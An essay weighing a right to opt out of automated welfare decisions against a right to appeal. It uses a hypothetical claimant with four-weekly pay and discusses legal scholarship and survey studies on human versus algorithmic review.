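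Suppose the software approves 95% of claims from eligible people with an ordinary monthly salary, 10% of the people it refuses appeal, and 60% of appeals succeed. A claimant in this group then has a 95.3% chance of approval. If caseworkers approve 96% of these claims, opting out raises her chance by less than one percentage point and probably means a longer wait. The software will refuse Marta's claim, because two paydays put her over the limit. Without opting out, she has a 6% chance of approval if she is as likely to appeal as everyone else, and a 60% chance if she is certain to appeal. If caseworkers approve 90% of claims like hers, she should opt out.

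The opt-out is therefore most valuable to people whose cases the software handles badly and to people who wouldn't manage an appeal. But Marta doesn't know s. To work it out, she would have to know that the software adds up a month's wages and that March will count against her, and few claimants know that much about a government computer system.

### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and concluded that none supports a general right. On accuracy, Huq argued that machines can classify and predict with fewer errors than people, and that a legal preference for humans could discourage agencies from improving their machines. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

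One possible argument for human decisions is that people deserve to take part in a decision and hear the reasons for it. Huq answered that governments do many serious things without giving reasons, such as stopping people in the street or declining to hear their cases at the US Supreme Court. Human officials can't always explain how they reached a conclusion either.

Huq also doubted that human decisions are more dignified. In a mass system such as welfare, a hurried stranger may examine a claimant's failings and perhaps come to dislike her. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, quotes this argument with approval in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), and adds that many people already like fully automated systems. For example, eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used this tool are more inclined to return to the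 site than those who never had a dispute.

The remaining grounds were that machines don't reason about each person individually and that their spread may shift power in society. Huq didn't think either justified a general right.

Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a fraud model is well calibrated if about 30% of the claims it rates as 30% likely to be fraudulent really are. Huq's idea is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. He also argued that the state shouldn't use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision needs moral judgment.

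The agency could solve part of Marta's problem by adding one question to its form, asking how often people are paid, so that the software could treat everyone on four-weekly pay correctly. This would help far more people than an opt-out, including those who would never have used one.

But somebody has to discover that the question is missing, and a better system next year won't help Marta pay her rent in April. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. A right to a good system would give someone like Taylor a reason to complain about the check, but she would still need a person with the power to correct her file.

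Much of Huq's argument is also about prediction, but many benefit decisions depend on existing facts. Nobody needs to predict Marta's pay, because her payslips show it.

### Appeals or audits

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq later criticised individual appeals. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students partly from data about their schools. Many students were furious, and they could not appeal against the predictive part of the grade. Huq sympathised but thought that individual appeals could have made things worse. Wealthier families would probably have appealed more often. If soft-hearted reviewers had raised the grades of some children from these families who deserved low ones, the appeals would have added errors as well as inequality.

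The article also draws on research dating back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments with simple statistical rules. According to Huq, later work supports the view that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. He therefore argues that people should have a right to challenge the system as a whole, enforced by regular audits or an ombudsman.

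Meehl's work is weaker evidence against Marta's appeal than it may seem, because she would bring new information. Meehl accepted that if a statistical rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. Marta's payslips would likewise give the reviewer information that the automated decision lacked. Huq's warning applies much better to a reviewer who only rereads the file and learns nothing new.

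Huq's argument about inequality is stronger when people are competing. If a university has a fixed number of places, a student who wins a higher grade on appeal can take a place that would have gone to someone else. Similarly, moving one family up a housing waiting list pushes another family back. But Marta's rent payment doesn't normally reduce another tenant's, so abolishing her appeal would make the system more equal only by leaving her without money she is entitled to.

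In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observe that American proposals for regulating AI focus on whole systems and on what organisations must do in advance. They want to add an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that gives people a fair hearing before or after the state acts against them.

They describe four models of contestation, which vary in two respects. A law can set precise rules or a flexible standard, and it can provide only a procedure or also give people a substantive right to rely on. For Marta, a precise rule might be a hearing within 30 days, and a flexible standard might be "a fair opportunity to respond". Either would get her a hearing, but to win it she also needs a substantive right, such as a right to have misleading monthly pay averaged. Laws on automated decisions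 often provide the procedure and leave the substance to benefits law, so a claimant can have a strong right to contest a refusal and still have no grounds for overturning it.

Lyons and co-authors also point out in Pursuit that guidelines often don't specify what people can contest. Marta might dispute the wage data. She might accept the data but dispute the rule, though that is harder if the software did what its designers intended. Or she might argue that the agency shouldn't have used an algorithm at all. An agency that accepted this last argument as grounds for an appeal would in effect be offering a late opt-out.

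Audits and appeals also depend on each other. An audit could reveal that the software refuses most people on four-weekly pay, but auditors often learn from appeals where to look. Michigan's auditor, for example, relied partly on appeal results. Even if an audit found this pattern, Marta would still need to appeal to get her own refusal overturned.

### A right to the machine

*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. The law would also prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel finds it odd that laws require human involvement most firmly where the stakes are highest, even if automation does better there, and that almost no law requires automation.

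Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines directly, not only on accuracy and speed but also on how many people each can serve, how well each can explain a decision, how easily others can trace its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and who is liable when it goes wrong. Lobel thinks people skip this comparison in debates about AI because they fear change and overrate their own judgment.

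One of the essay's examples is aviation. In some airspace, planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. The example only partly supports Lobel's case, because the pilots stay on board and have to keep up their training in case the autopilot fails.

The essay's example of criminal records is more relevant to benefits. Many Americans have a legal right to clear an old record but don't get through the paperwork. The law professor Colleen Chien has argued that the state should take on that burden by automating the process. A benefits agency could likewise pay people without a form when their records already show that they qualify. This deserves serious consideration because it could help people who are too tired or ill to claim.

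However, automating approvals is much easier to defend than automating refusals. Someone who gets the right payment in seconds has little reason to want a caseworker. An agency could give people a right to fast automatic approval and still have a caseworker decide every claim the software would refuse.

A duty to use either software or caseworkers, whichever does better on average, could also harm people in unusual situations. Suppose software gets 98% of claims right and caseworkers get 94%, but the software is wrong about everyone with two paydays in the month. The agency would have to use the software, and under a ban on human intervention Marta would have no chance of a correct decision. Comparing results by type of case would be better, though the agency can only do this for types it has recognised.

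### What people choose when they have a choice

If dignity and choice are reasons for an opt-out, people's preferences matter. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons, Senuri Wijenayake, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options varied in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a survey, they rated human review with participation fairest, and their reasons included dignity, being properly understood and having a better chance of winning.

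The last reason seems to matter a lot. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to be able to influence them. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued talking to a reviewer because they could influence the reviewer and make sure they were understood.

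This finding is uncomfortable for defenders of human review. A hearing is meant to let Marta influence the reviewer by explaining that her employer pays her every four weeks. But a claimant's charm or nervousness may also influence the reviewer, and may outweigh the strength of the case.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing the two forms of fallback. The researchers asked 267 people to judge the fairness of a loan decision, and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. People thought the process was fairer when it included a way to contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

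The result gives some support to appeals, but having a human oversee a loan algorithm is very different from choosing a caseworker instead of an algorithm. No published experiment seems to offer one group an opt-out and another an appeal for the same benefit claim. A useful experiment would make people wait for a human decision, since ticking "human" on a questionnaire has no downside.

*Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers asked to choose a decision-maker beforehand preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, especially if the algorithm offered a practical advantage. Price, accuracy, stakes, speed and default settings mattered most, according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*. Privacy didn't sway people either way. The Brookings article suggests that some people may prefer to reveal sensitive information to an algorithm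 because it doesn't moralise, while others may want an empathetic listener.

The researcher Schaap, quoted in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), also concludes that people choose whichever option gives them the best results or the most control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which describes three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic choices, notes that researchers now dispute that people are reluctant to use machines by default. But Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide.

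These studies are fairly consistent with each other if people mainly want a good result. Before a decision, they may expect the algorithm to be quick and accurate. After it rejects their claim, a human seems their best hope of a different answer. If so, many claimants would ignore an opt-out but later want an appeal, and ignoring the opt-out would be poor evidence that they never wanted a human.

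Defaults are also a problem for the argument from choice. If the form sends everyone to the software unless they tick a box, many people will have their cases decided by software without having chosen that. The same would be true of caseworkers if they were the default. An agency that wanted to respect people's choices could require them to choose between the two.

### Who benefits from an opt-out

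Suppose the software would wrongly refuse 1,000 people who are paid every four weeks, and half of them have an adviser who knows about the problem. If 40% of the advised group and 5% of the others opt out, and caseworkers get all of those claims right, 225 people receive help with their rent, 200 of whom have an adviser. The opt-out corrects more than a fifth of the errors, but it also makes people with an adviser eight times as likely to receive help as equally eligible people without one.

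An appeal might narrow the gap a little, because everyone who is refused is sent a letter saying so. But appealing also takes more work, and the people who most need help may be the least able to ask for it. Chatbots may help some claimants draft objections, but not those who never open the letter.

The gap is a reason to reach the other 775 people, but it is a poor argument for taking the money away from the 225. The agency could find the 775 by searching the wage records, but it would first have to know about the problem, and it might learn of that only from claimants who ask for a person.

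People who opt out can also end up worse off, since they may wait longer and a caseworker might refuse a claim that the software would have approved. Some loan applicants in the study by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues saw this tension. They wanted human involvement but also a timely decision, and they wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently.

Consistency is an advantage of software. Two caseworkers might disagree about whether to average Marta's pay, whereas a program gives the same answer each time. But in her case the program consistently treats a €1,300 monthly income as €2,400. Her co-worker on the same wages, who claims in May after a month with one payday, would have a recorded income of €1,200 and qualify. The program applies the same rule to both of them but reaches different results, even though they earn the same. A caseworker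 could correct that, and clear written guidance on averaging would make the next caseworker more likely to do the same.

A fresh decision on request would remove the gamble, since Marta would see the automated result before choosing. It would also give everyone a second chance at approval, including people the software had correctly refused, and the agency would have to pay for the extra decisions.

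### When the caseworker also uses AI

The right to a human decision has become popular. *The right to human decision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others as supporters of the right. Together with similar endorsements, their support covers most of the world's population. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses the right as a possible new human right, though the idea that digital rights are turning into human rights is controversial.

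The ICML paper warns that it isn't always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision, and that people and AI working together will make this even less clear. Suppose Marta opts out and a caseworker opens her file. An AI tool has summarised her form. Another finds the relevant page of the manual, drafts questions for her employer and writes a letter with the reasons for the decision. The caseworker edits the letter and signs it. Each tool may be harmless by itself, but if the summary leaves out her pay dates, the caseworker may never think of averaging.

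Huq's test is whether a person exercises judgment after the machine has classified someone. It works for an appeal against a finished decision, but less well when AI contributes at every stage, from the first summary to the final letter, because the caseworker's judgment is then mixed with the machine's output.

Banning all AI tools would be simple but probably a bad solution. People who opt out could lose translation, accurate calculations and quick searches of the rules, making decisions about them slower and worse than decisions about everyone else. Appeals have a similar problem. *Conceptualising Contestability*, by Lyons and co-authors, identifies as open questions which rules a new human decision should follow and whether the reviewer may use the information that the machine produced.

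How much AI is acceptable may depend on why Marta asked for a person. If she wanted the most accurate decision, a caseworker with a good assistant could be ideal. If she objects on principle to a machine judging her, even a suggested result is too much, though she would presumably accept a calculator. If she wants to avoid a mistake in the agency's software, the assistant has to be independent of that software. An assistant that reads the same wage record and applies the same limit will recommend refusing her again. Experiments on deference suggest that some caseworkers would accept its answer even though they could have reached the right one alone.
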